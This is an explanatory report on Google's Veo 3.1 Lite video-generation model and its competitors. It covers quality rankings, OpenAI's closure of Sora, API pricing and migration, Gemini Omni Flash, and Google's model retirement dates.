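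In spring 2026, Lite was one of the cheapest models of about its quality that a developer could buy, and at 720p it had a clear advantage over the better-known ones. Developers who cared most about quality had a reason to pay more for Seedance if they could get access to it. The case for paying more for Veo 3.1 Standard was weaker because voters saw so little difference between it and Lite, and it rested mainly on features that the votes did not test.

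### What the votes leave out

In blind votes, people choose which of two short clips they like better, so Lite's lack of support for reference images and scene extension does not affect its score. Standard's 4K output does not help its ranking either, because Artificial Analysis reduces larger videos to 1080p before showing them.

The rules may also disadvantage Google's models slightly. Artificial Analysis now asks for ten-second clips, or a model's longest clip if the model can't generate one that long. An eight-second Veo clip may therefore compete against a rival's ten-second clip, and some voters may prefer the longer one.

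A model's ranking can depend on whether its videos are judged with sound. In mid-2026 Seedance and HappyHorse were level in text-to-video with sound, but HappyHorse led by 84 points in the separate ranking for silent video, which means voters would choose it over Seedance 62% of the time. The silent ranking is therefore more useful to a developer who plans to replace the soundtrack.

A vote also does not show whether either clip was good enough to use. CalMatters and The Markup, two American news organisations, tested Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 on traditional and popular dances. In about a third of the videos, a dancer's appearance changed from frame to frame, and there were also errors in movement and limbs, according to The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026). Dance is hard for these models, so a slow shot of a house would probably fail less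 often.

Models rank differently on tests of more specific skills. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) tested whether models could solve reasoning problems by generating a video of the solution. Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0 practically tied, at 3.55 and 3.52, although voters strongly preferred Seedance's clips.

*RigidBench* (2026) tested how well eight image-to-video models showed solid objects moving, using 100 examples. The two versions of Seedance had the lowest error in the paths of movement, but their frames had the least structural similarity to the reference footage. A small open version of Wan2.2 had the greatest similarity. Veo 3.1 Standard and Fast scored almost the same on most measures, which agrees with the votes.

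None of these tests included Lite, and no careful hands-on test of it seems to exist. Lite is closely related to Fast, so its results would probably be similar, but a cheaper model can keep its general appeal and still lose a particular ability, as the distilled versions of HunyuanVideo did. Developers whose products depend on accurate movement or readable text would learn more from trying Lite than from its ranking.

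Later editions may not help either. The October image-to-video ranking from Artificial Analysis still includes Standard and Fast but no longer lists Lite.

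## OpenAI's closure of Sora a week earlier

On 24 March 2026, a week before Lite appeared, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, including the phone app it had launched six months before and the API through which developers bought clips. The closure left those developers looking for a new supplier, and some of the press treated Lite as Google's response.

### What closed, and when

OpenAI announced the decision in a short post on X that gave no dates. It later published the dates in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and the API on 24 September. OpenAI urged users to export their videos because it planned to delete their data permanently. Customers could spend unused credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

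OpenAI also dropped video generation in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TheWrap's *RIP Sora*. OpenAI's help page gives no separate date for this change. The company's original launch post for the model now directs readers to ChatGPT to make still images.

OpenAI gave developers six months' notice, the minimum it promises for generally available models. *Deprecations*, its list of retired products, normally includes a replacement model, but it lists none for Sora.

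### OpenAI's reasons

An OpenAI spokesperson briefly explained the closure in a statement to Engadget, citing focus and growing demand for computing (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). To advance robotics, the Sora research team would continue to work on world simulation, which means training models to predict how objects behave in the physical world.

OpenAI had already described world simulation as the researchers' aim in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the post that launched the app. It was therefore ending the products while keeping part of the research behind them.

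MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the closure would free resources for the company's next AI models. In an interview about a week later, Altman said he loved Sora but OpenAI needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies (Business Today, 2026).

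### What reporters added

Press reports on the commercial background to the closure often relied on unnamed sources. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Drops Sora Short-Form AI Video Platform* (2026) cites two reports that are consistent with Altman's explanation. Reuters reported that Sora's demand for computing had taken capacity away from other teams, and WIRED reported that OpenAI was narrowing its business before a planned stock market listing.

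The app had also lost much of its audience. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The analytics firm Appfigures found that new downloads had already fallen 32% from November to December.

The most widely repeated figure is a loss of about $1 million a day. It comes from the Wall Street Journal, which attributed it to one unnamed person in a passage quoted by Kotaku. The newspaper also reported that daily users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* gives the same figure as the cost of running the app, which differs from a loss because it doesn't subtract income.

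A loss of $1 million a day across 500,000 daily users is $2 per user. On OpenAI's API, $2 bought 20 seconds of video, so the reported loss is believable for an app whose users made a clip or two a day. But nobody has published the accounts behind the reported loss, and the reports do not separate the app from the API. They do not show that OpenAI lost money on developers who paid by the second, or that Google must lose money on Lite.

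According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's investigation, competition from Anthropic was the decisive reason for closing Sora. OpenAI wanted to use its limited computing power for coding tools, business customers and AI agents, and had cancelled training runs for new video models. This is the reporters' interpretation of OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI did not name Anthropic in its statement.

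OpenAI also did not mention the complaints about Sora's content. At first, users could put well-known characters into almost any scene unless the owner opted out. OpenAI backed down after Hollywood protested. It also restricted videos of public figures, including Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson, but only after family estates and an actors' union objected, according to AP (2026). The Journal reported that some people at OpenAI worried that low-quality clips would damage the company's reputation.

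These complaints may have made it easier for OpenAI to give up Sora, but there is little sign that they were the deciding reason. One day before the announcement, OpenAI had published a post about using Sora safely and promised to keep strengthening its protections, according to press coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Either the people responsible for the post did not know Sora would close, or OpenAI wanted better protections for its remaining months.

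A shortage of computing power is the best-supported explanation for the closure, because OpenAI gave it publicly and the reporting agrees. Falling use strengthens this explanation. An app with fewer users needs less computing power, but giving it chips that other teams want is also harder to justify.

### The end of the Disney agreement

The closure also ended a planned partnership with Disney. On 11 December 2025 the two companies had announced a three-year licence that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and show a selection of the videos on Disney+. Some people expected a lot from the deal, as in Fortune's headline *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025).

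OpenAI's agreement with Disney was less final than the coverage suggested. *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* reported that OpenAI had described it as "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements". A source told Axios that no money ever changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a set price, so the licence would not have brought Disney a cash fee.

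Accounts differ on how much warning Disney had. A Reuters story published by BusinessWorld, *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, reports that teams from both companies met on the Monday evening to work on a Sora project, and that the Disney team learned of the closure 30 minutes after the meeting. Reuters' source called it "a big rug-pull". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reports that Altman said he had warned Bob Iger, Disney's former chief executive, and Iger's successor, Josh D'Amaro, before the decision. Both accounts can be true if Disney's leaders did not pass the warning on.

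Disney may not have regretted the outcome much. TheWrap described unease inside the company about letting the public put its characters into new scenes, and filmmakers disliked the idea of Disney distributing such clips without their consent. Laura Martin, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, thought leaving the deal would reduce friction with performers and writers during union negotiations.

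In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let a start-up adapt Sora and sell it to filmmakers. The start-up's founders include Jeffrey Katzenberg, a veteran film executive, and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up, but the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Neither company had commented. The report describes professional film tools and does not mention reopening the API.

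### What developers lost

OpenAI sold two versions of its model through the API. Sora 2 was cheaper and meant for quick drafts and social media, while Sora 2 Pro offered better quality and higher resolution. The prices below come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. A second, unlabeled set of video prices on the list is exactly half the first, so these are probably the rates for batch processing.

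| Model | Picture | Price per second | Probable batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 720p | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 720p | $0.30 | $0.15 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1792×1024 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1080p | $0.70 | $0.35 |

At 720p, Sora 2 cost twice as much as Lite, or the same if the developer could wait for batch processing. At 1080p, which OpenAI offered only on Sora 2 Pro, an eight-second clip cost $5.60, compared with $0.64 on Lite.

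Sora's advantage was in its features. OpenAI's guide, *Video generation with Sora*, describes several that Lite lacks.

| Feature | Sora 2 API | Veo 3.1 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single clip | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Extending a clip | Up to 120 seconds in total | No |
| Changing a finished clip with a new prompt | Yes | No |
| Reusable characters | Up to two per video, not human | No |
| Opening image | Yes, without human faces | Yes, including adults |
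| Batch processing | Yes | None listed |
| Webhook message when a job fails | Yes | None listed |

The character feature let a developer upload a short video of, for example, a company's cartoon mascot once and then name the mascot in later prompts. Editing let a developer keep a clip's movement and composition while changing one thing, such as the colour of a car. With Lite, the developer would have to generate a new clip, and other details might change too.

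Lite is more permissive about people than Sora's API. OpenAI blocked real people and rejected any opening image that showed a human face. An estate agent could not animate a staff portrait on Sora's API but could try it on Lite, subject to Google's filters.

### Moving an application to Veo

A developer moving from Sora would find the basic program familiar, because Sora's API handled jobs in much the same way as Google's. The developer would need a Google account and access key, and would have to rewrite the request. OpenAI took the picture size as one value, such as 1280x720, while Google takes the resolution and aspect ratio separately. Sora also required an opening image to match the video's size exactly.

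OpenAI's download links expired within an hour, while Google keeps a finished video for two days. A program that already saved each Sora clip promptly would therefore need little change to how it stores videos.

Clip length is a bigger problem. Suppose a company makes 20-second advertisements with its mascot at 720p. Sora 2 could make each one in a single request for $2.00. With Lite, the company would generate two eight-second clips and one four-second clip for $1.00, then join them, but the mascot might look different in each. Veo 3.1 Fast accepts reference images, which would help keep the mascot consistent, but only for eight-second clips. Three of those cost $2.40 after Google's April price cut, and the company would still have to join them. Lite therefore saves money on simple, short clips, but replacing Sora could cost more for applications built around its characters or long scenes.

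Usage limits could also make it harder to switch from Sora to Veo. OpenAI's page for *Sora 2* lists 50 requests per minute for customers in its lowest paid tier. New Gemini API customers could make only ten Veo requests a day. A service that had run on Sora would need a higher Google tier or Vertex AI, where Google Cloud states a limit of 50 requests per minute for Lite.

Developers would also have to test their old prompts. Paying staff to watch the test clips and revise the prompts would probably cost more than generating the clips.

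Anyone who waited until the last day and then chose Lite on the Gemini API would have had to move again within four weeks, because Google had scheduled Lite's shutdown there for 22 October.

### Was Lite a response to the closure?

Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind opened his X post announcing Lite with "Video's here to stay" (reproduced in TestingCatalog, 2026). The rest of the post covers Lite's low cost and the coming price cut to Fast, and does not mention Sora. AIChief's *Google Throws Shade at OpenAI's Sora*, a summary of an item in The Verge, suggests that The Verge took the opening as a dig at OpenAI. That is a natural reading, since developers would have had little need for such reassurance before OpenAI closed Sora.

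Li's headline about Google's commitment to video went further than Google did. The company had promised only to continue its "commitment to making video generation more available to developers". That was an ordinary closing line for a product launch, and it would have made sense even if Sora had stayed open.

A joke in a post is weak evidence of why Google made Lite. Google would have had to train, test and document the model before selling it, and seven days is very little time for that. No public evidence suggests that Google knew of OpenAI's decision in advance. But Google could have moved the launch date or changed the announcement within a week.

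Google could also have changed its prices, so any effect of Sora's closure is more likely to show in the cut to Fast's price. From 7 April, Fast cost $0.10 a second at 720p, the same as OpenAI charged for Sora 2. Google may have chosen that price to win over Sora's customers, who now had six months to find another supplier. It may equally have planned to match Sora while Sora was still a competitor, or picked a round number.

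Losing a competitor usually makes it easier for a company to keep its prices up. Google had other reasons to cut them. xAI was selling video for less than Fast, and Google had already lowered its Veo prices in September 2025, three weeks before the Sora app came out. The closure probably influenced how Kilpatrick introduced Lite, but it is very unlikely to be the reason Google built the model. Whether it affected the release date or the prices is unknown.

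Competition from Google may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to close Sora. Martin, the Needham analyst, suggested that OpenAI had realised it could not spend enough to overtake Google in video. OpenAI has not said so, and the Journal's account gives more weight to pressure from Anthropic.

### Why Google could stay

Google designs its own AI chips and used them to train Veo 3. OpenAI relied on partners, including Nvidia, AMD and Oracle, to expand its computing capacity, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Google may pay less for each clip because it does not pay another chip designer's profit margin, but it has not published what Lite costs to run or confirmed which chips run it. Having its own chips also does not give Google unlimited capacity, and Axios reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power.

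Google also had an established way to sell video to businesses. It had offered Veo to Vertex AI customers since December 2024, at first in a private preview, as The Daily Upside reported at the time. Those companies could add video to a cloud service they already paid for. OpenAI had business customers too, but it chose to use its computing capacity for coding tools and other products for them. Google has not disclosed how many of its cloud customers buy Veo clips.

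The clearest difference is that Google already owned YouTube, one of the world's largest video sites, and had put Veo into its short-video service, YouTube Shorts. OpenAI had tried to build a new social network around Sora's videos and could not keep its audience. "Google has to win there," Martin said of video. Android Authority's opinion article *The real reason why Gemini Veo won, and ChatGPT Sora failed* (2026) similarly credited Veo's success to easy access and Google's other products. Google does not appear to have published how much Veo adds to YouTube's viewing or income, so the size of this advantage is a matter of judgement.

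## Gemini Omni Flash and the place left for Veo 3.1 Lite

Gemini Omni Flash is a newer Google model that both generates and edits video. Google opened it to developers on 30 June 2026, three months after Lite's release. By November it cost less than Veo 3.1 Fast at every resolution both models offer, but more than Lite at 720p and 1080p. By then Google had set a date to shut Lite down on the Gemini API, though it still listed the model on Google Cloud.

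### How Omni differs from Veo

To change something in a Veo clip, a developer usually has to generate another one. With Omni, they can follow up with an instruction such as "make the shoe red", and the model produces a new version that should keep everything else the same. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* calls this conversational editing. At launch, developers could make up to three such edits in a row.

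The two models also use images differently. Veo's image-to-video uses the image as the opening frame, while Omni infers the image's purpose from the prompt. In one of Google's examples, a drawing of a fish jumping out of water only guides the movement, and the prompt includes an instruction not to show the drawing.

Google describes Omni as processing text, images, audio and video together, but the API did not accept audio references at launch. In August, Google's documentation page *Gemini Omni Flash* still listed only text, images and video as inputs. Google had also held back features that change speech in a video while it tested their safety, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*.

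A program written for Lite needs new code to use Omni. Google's basic example for Omni sends one request and receives the video in the reply, without checking a job's status every few seconds.

### From the first release to version 1.2

Google launched Omni Flash for consumers on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference, according to Build Fast with AI's *Gemini Omni Flash Review* (2026). Paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and Flow, and YouTube Shorts offered it free. Clips lasted up to ten seconds. Google told eWeek that this was a deliberate choice and not a technical limit.

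The developer preview followed on 30 June, the date Google had set for shutting down Veo 2 and Veo 3 on the Gemini API. Google's shutdown notice directed users of those models to Veo 3.1, not Omni. The documentation it added on 30 June included guides to both Omni and Veo 3.1. Tech Dev Notes described the Veo 3.1 guide as one for "high-fidelity video generation".

Omni could not yet fully replace Veo 3.1. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* said that Omni could not extend a scene and had some trouble keeping characters consistent when the scene changed. The API also accepted short reference videos, but the model did not process them correctly.

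Version 1.1 filled some of these gaps. Nangia and Fortin (2026) announced it on 27 August in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. The generally available release added scene extension, control of the first and last frames, and a choice of resolutions from 360p (about 640×360 pixels) to 4K. According to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* (2026), it could use up to ten seconds of earlier footage when extending a clip. Veo's extension feature uses only the last second.

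On 5 November, Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that the model would offer 15-second clips and a 30% price cut. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that developers can set the clip length to any whole number of seconds from three to 15. According to Google's changelog, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the model accepts up to six reference images, and Google doubled the usage limits for paying customers. The changelog lists a total limit of 30 seconds for extended videos, although TechRepublic had reported 40 seconds for version 1.1.

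### What a second of Omni video costs

Google charges for Omni by the token, the unit it also uses to bill for text. Each second of video counts as a fixed number of tokens, which depends on the picture size. At 720p the number is 5,792, so the preview and version 1.1, at $17.50 per million tokens, cost

$$5{,}792\times\frac{\$17.50}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx\$0.101\text{ per second.}$$

At version 1.2's price of $12 per million tokens, the same calculation gives about $0.070. Google Cloud's late-November price list gives the same token rates for all versions, so customers get the whole price cut. The table compares the cost of each picture size at those rates with Veo's prices for video with sound.

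| Picture size | Tokens per second | Omni 1.1 | Omni 1.2 | Veo 3.1 Lite | Veo 3.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | 1,931 | $0.034 | $0.023 | Not offered | Not offered |
| 720p | 5,792 | $0.101 | $0.070 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| 1080p | 8,688 | $0.152 | $0.104 | $0.08 | $0.12 |
| 4K | 17,376 | $0.304 | $0.209 | Not offered | $0.30 |

The actual bill is slightly higher because Google also charges for the prompt, any images and the text the model produces while it plans the clip. A reference image costs less than a fifth of a cent, and 1,000 tokens of planning text cost just under one cent.

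Omni makes 1080p and 4K video by enlarging a smaller picture, and Google charges separately for enlarging an existing clip. Omni's 1080p token rate is exactly its 720p rate plus the charge for enlarging 720p video to 1080p, or 1.5 times the 720p rate. Lite's 1080p price is 1.6 times its 720p price. The similarity makes it a little more likely that Lite also enlarges a smaller picture, but Google may have chosen similar markups for different methods.

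### Is Lite still Google's cheapest video?

Lite still has the lowest price per second at 720p and 1080p. Omni 1.2 costs 39% more at 720p and 30% more at 1080p. But Google's cheapest video is now Omni's 360p output, at about 2.3 cents a second. That is less than half of Lite's lowest price with sound, and also less than the three cents a second that silent Lite video costs on Google Cloud. A 360p picture has a quarter of the pixels of a 720p one, so it is better for drafts than for most finished videos.

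Lite can also cost more per clip than Omni at 1080p, because it only makes eight-second clips at that resolution, for $0.64 each. Google lists no such restriction for Omni. On Omni 1.2, a four-second 1080p clip costs about $0.42, and a six-second one costs slightly less than $0.64.

Low-resolution drafts can make Omni cheaper at 720p too. A developer can generate several drafts at 360p, choose one and pay about 3.5 cents a second to enlarge it to 720p. The table shows the cost of one usable eight-second clip made this way.

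| Attempts needed | Lite at 720p | Omni 1.2 at 720p | Omni 1.2 at 360p, with the chosen clip enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.56 | $0.46 |
| 2 | $0.80 | $1.11 | $0.65 |
| 4 | $1.60 | $2.22 | $1.02 |
| 10 | $4.00 | $5.56 | $2.13 |

Lite is cheaper only if the first attempt succeeds. If developers accept the same share of clips from both models, Omni's drafts save money on average when that share is below about 77%. At version 1.1's prices, the threshold was 32%, so the November price cut removed much of Lite's advantage.

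The comparison assumes that a 360p clip looks good enough after enlargement. Enlarging cannot reliably restore detail that the model never generated, such as small print on a package. Faults in hands or faces may also be harder to notice in a small draft. For a video meant for a large screen, a developer should compare a few enlarged clips with Lite's before choosing the cheaper method.

### What a developer gains and loses by moving

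| | Veo 3.1 Lite | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 3 to 15 seconds |
| Reference images | No | Up to six |
| Extending a clip | No | Up to 30 seconds in total |
| Editing a finished clip | No | Yes |
| First and last frames | Yes | Yes, in clips of up to 10 seconds |
| Largest picture | 1080p | 4K |
| Cheaper silent video | Yes, on Google Cloud | None listed |
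| Stage | Preview | Generally available |

The 30-second advertisement that takes four clips on Lite would need only two on Omni 1.2, and at 720p it would cost about $2.09 instead of $1.50. For the extra 59 cents, the developer would have one join instead of three and could use reference images to keep the presenter looking the same. Most advertisers would probably find that worthwhile.

Editing is useful when a clip is nearly right. Editing an eight-second clip at 720p costs up to about $0.63, including the charge for sending the original back to the model. A new clip on Lite costs $0.40 but may lose the parts that worked. Editing can therefore be cheaper if it succeeds the first time and Lite would need two or more attempts.

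The property website has less to gain. Its 10,000 six-second clips a month would cost about $4,170 on Omni 1.2 at 720p, compared with $3,000 on Lite with sound or $1,800 without. The clips are short and unrelated, so longer scenes and consistent characters would add little.

Omni may also produce better video. When it reached developers, it led a public ranking of video generators based on blind votes, with 1,527 points. In the ranking for video editing, it came second with 1,347, 30 points behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, so voters would prefer Seedance about 54% of the time. In Google's tests, human raters put Omni first for editing, across 504 examples. These scores predate versions 1.1 and 1.2, and they use a different scale from the Artificial Analysis ranking that included Lite. No published test seems to compare Omni with Lite directly.

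Omni is a stronger rival to Fast than to Lite. It costs 30% less than Fast at 720p and 4K and 13% less at 1080p, makes longer clips and accepts more reference images. At 720p, Omni with sound costs less than even silent Fast video on Google Cloud. Lite has a clearer role as the cheapest choice for short, simple clips that usually work the first time.

### Lite's status in late 2026

In August, Google still listed Lite on the Gemini API as a preview at its launch prices. On 5 September, Tech Dev Notes recorded a change to the Veo 2 documentation, which still told developers to move to the Veo 3.1 previews or the stable versions on Google Cloud. Within four weeks, Google had set 22 October as the shutdown date for all three previews, including Lite.

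Developers could easily have missed the date. Google had not mentioned it in its changelog by 13 October, nine days before the planned shutdown. Lite is also absent from the later entries that Releasebot reproduced, from 27 October to 3 December. *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a list that oaoage compiled from the companies' retirement pages on 29 November, includes no Veo 3.1 model among those due to close in the following two months. This is consistent with the October shutdown having gone ahead, but Google could also have withdrawn the date.

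Google Cloud's position is clearer, since in December it still listed Lite as a preview with no retirement date. Its late-November price list showed the same prices as at launch. The price list alone would be weak evidence that the model was still available, because it also includes much older models such as Imagen 1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

By then, Lite had been in preview on Google Cloud for eight months. Google had released a stable version of Veo 3.1 Fast there only about a month after its preview. Google has not announced a decision on Lite, but the long wait suggests that it may not intend to make the model generally available, especially now that Omni is a stable and increasingly cheap alternative.

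### What earlier retirements suggest

Google's recent video models have had short lives on the Gemini API, whether it called them previews or stable.

| Model | Stage | Available from | Closure or replacement date set by Google | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | Stable | 9 April 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Nearly 15 months |
| Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast | Stable | 9 September 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Under 10 months |
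| Veo 3.1 Standard and Fast | Preview | 15 October 2025 | 22 October 2026 | 12 months |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Preview | 31 March 2026 | 22 October 2026 | Under 7 months |
| Omni Flash, first version | Preview | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 3 months |
| Omni 1.1 Flash | Stable | 27 August 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Just over 3 months |

Google gave only 15 days' notice before retiring Veo 2 and Veo 3, even though both were labeled stable. The only replacements it offered on the same service were the Veo 3.1 previews. A developer who followed that advice in June had to plan another move less than four months later.

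Google made the retirement of Omni 1.1 less disruptive than that of Veo 2 and Veo 3. From 3 December, it automatically sent requests for version 1.1 to version 1.2 and charged the lower price, so most programs could keep running unchanged. Programs that depended on the exact look of version 1.1, or on extending a video beyond 30 seconds, could still have problems. Google did not offer automatic routing for Veo 2 or Veo 3, and told developers to update their programs to avoid interruptions.

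Google Cloud customers generally get more time. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* lists 30 June 2027 as the retirement date for the first Omni version, nine months after Google planned to deprecate it on the Gemini API. Google Cloud discontinued the preview of Veo 3.1 Fast after less than six months, but by then customers had had more than four months to move to the stable version.

Lite has no stable version to move to, so a business that relies on it needs another model ready. It can make the change easier by keeping the code that calls Lite separate from the rest of its program and testing its usual prompts on Omni in advance. It should also budget for a higher price, since the same amount of 720p video would cost about 39% more on Omni 1.2 and twice as much on Veo 3.1 Fast.
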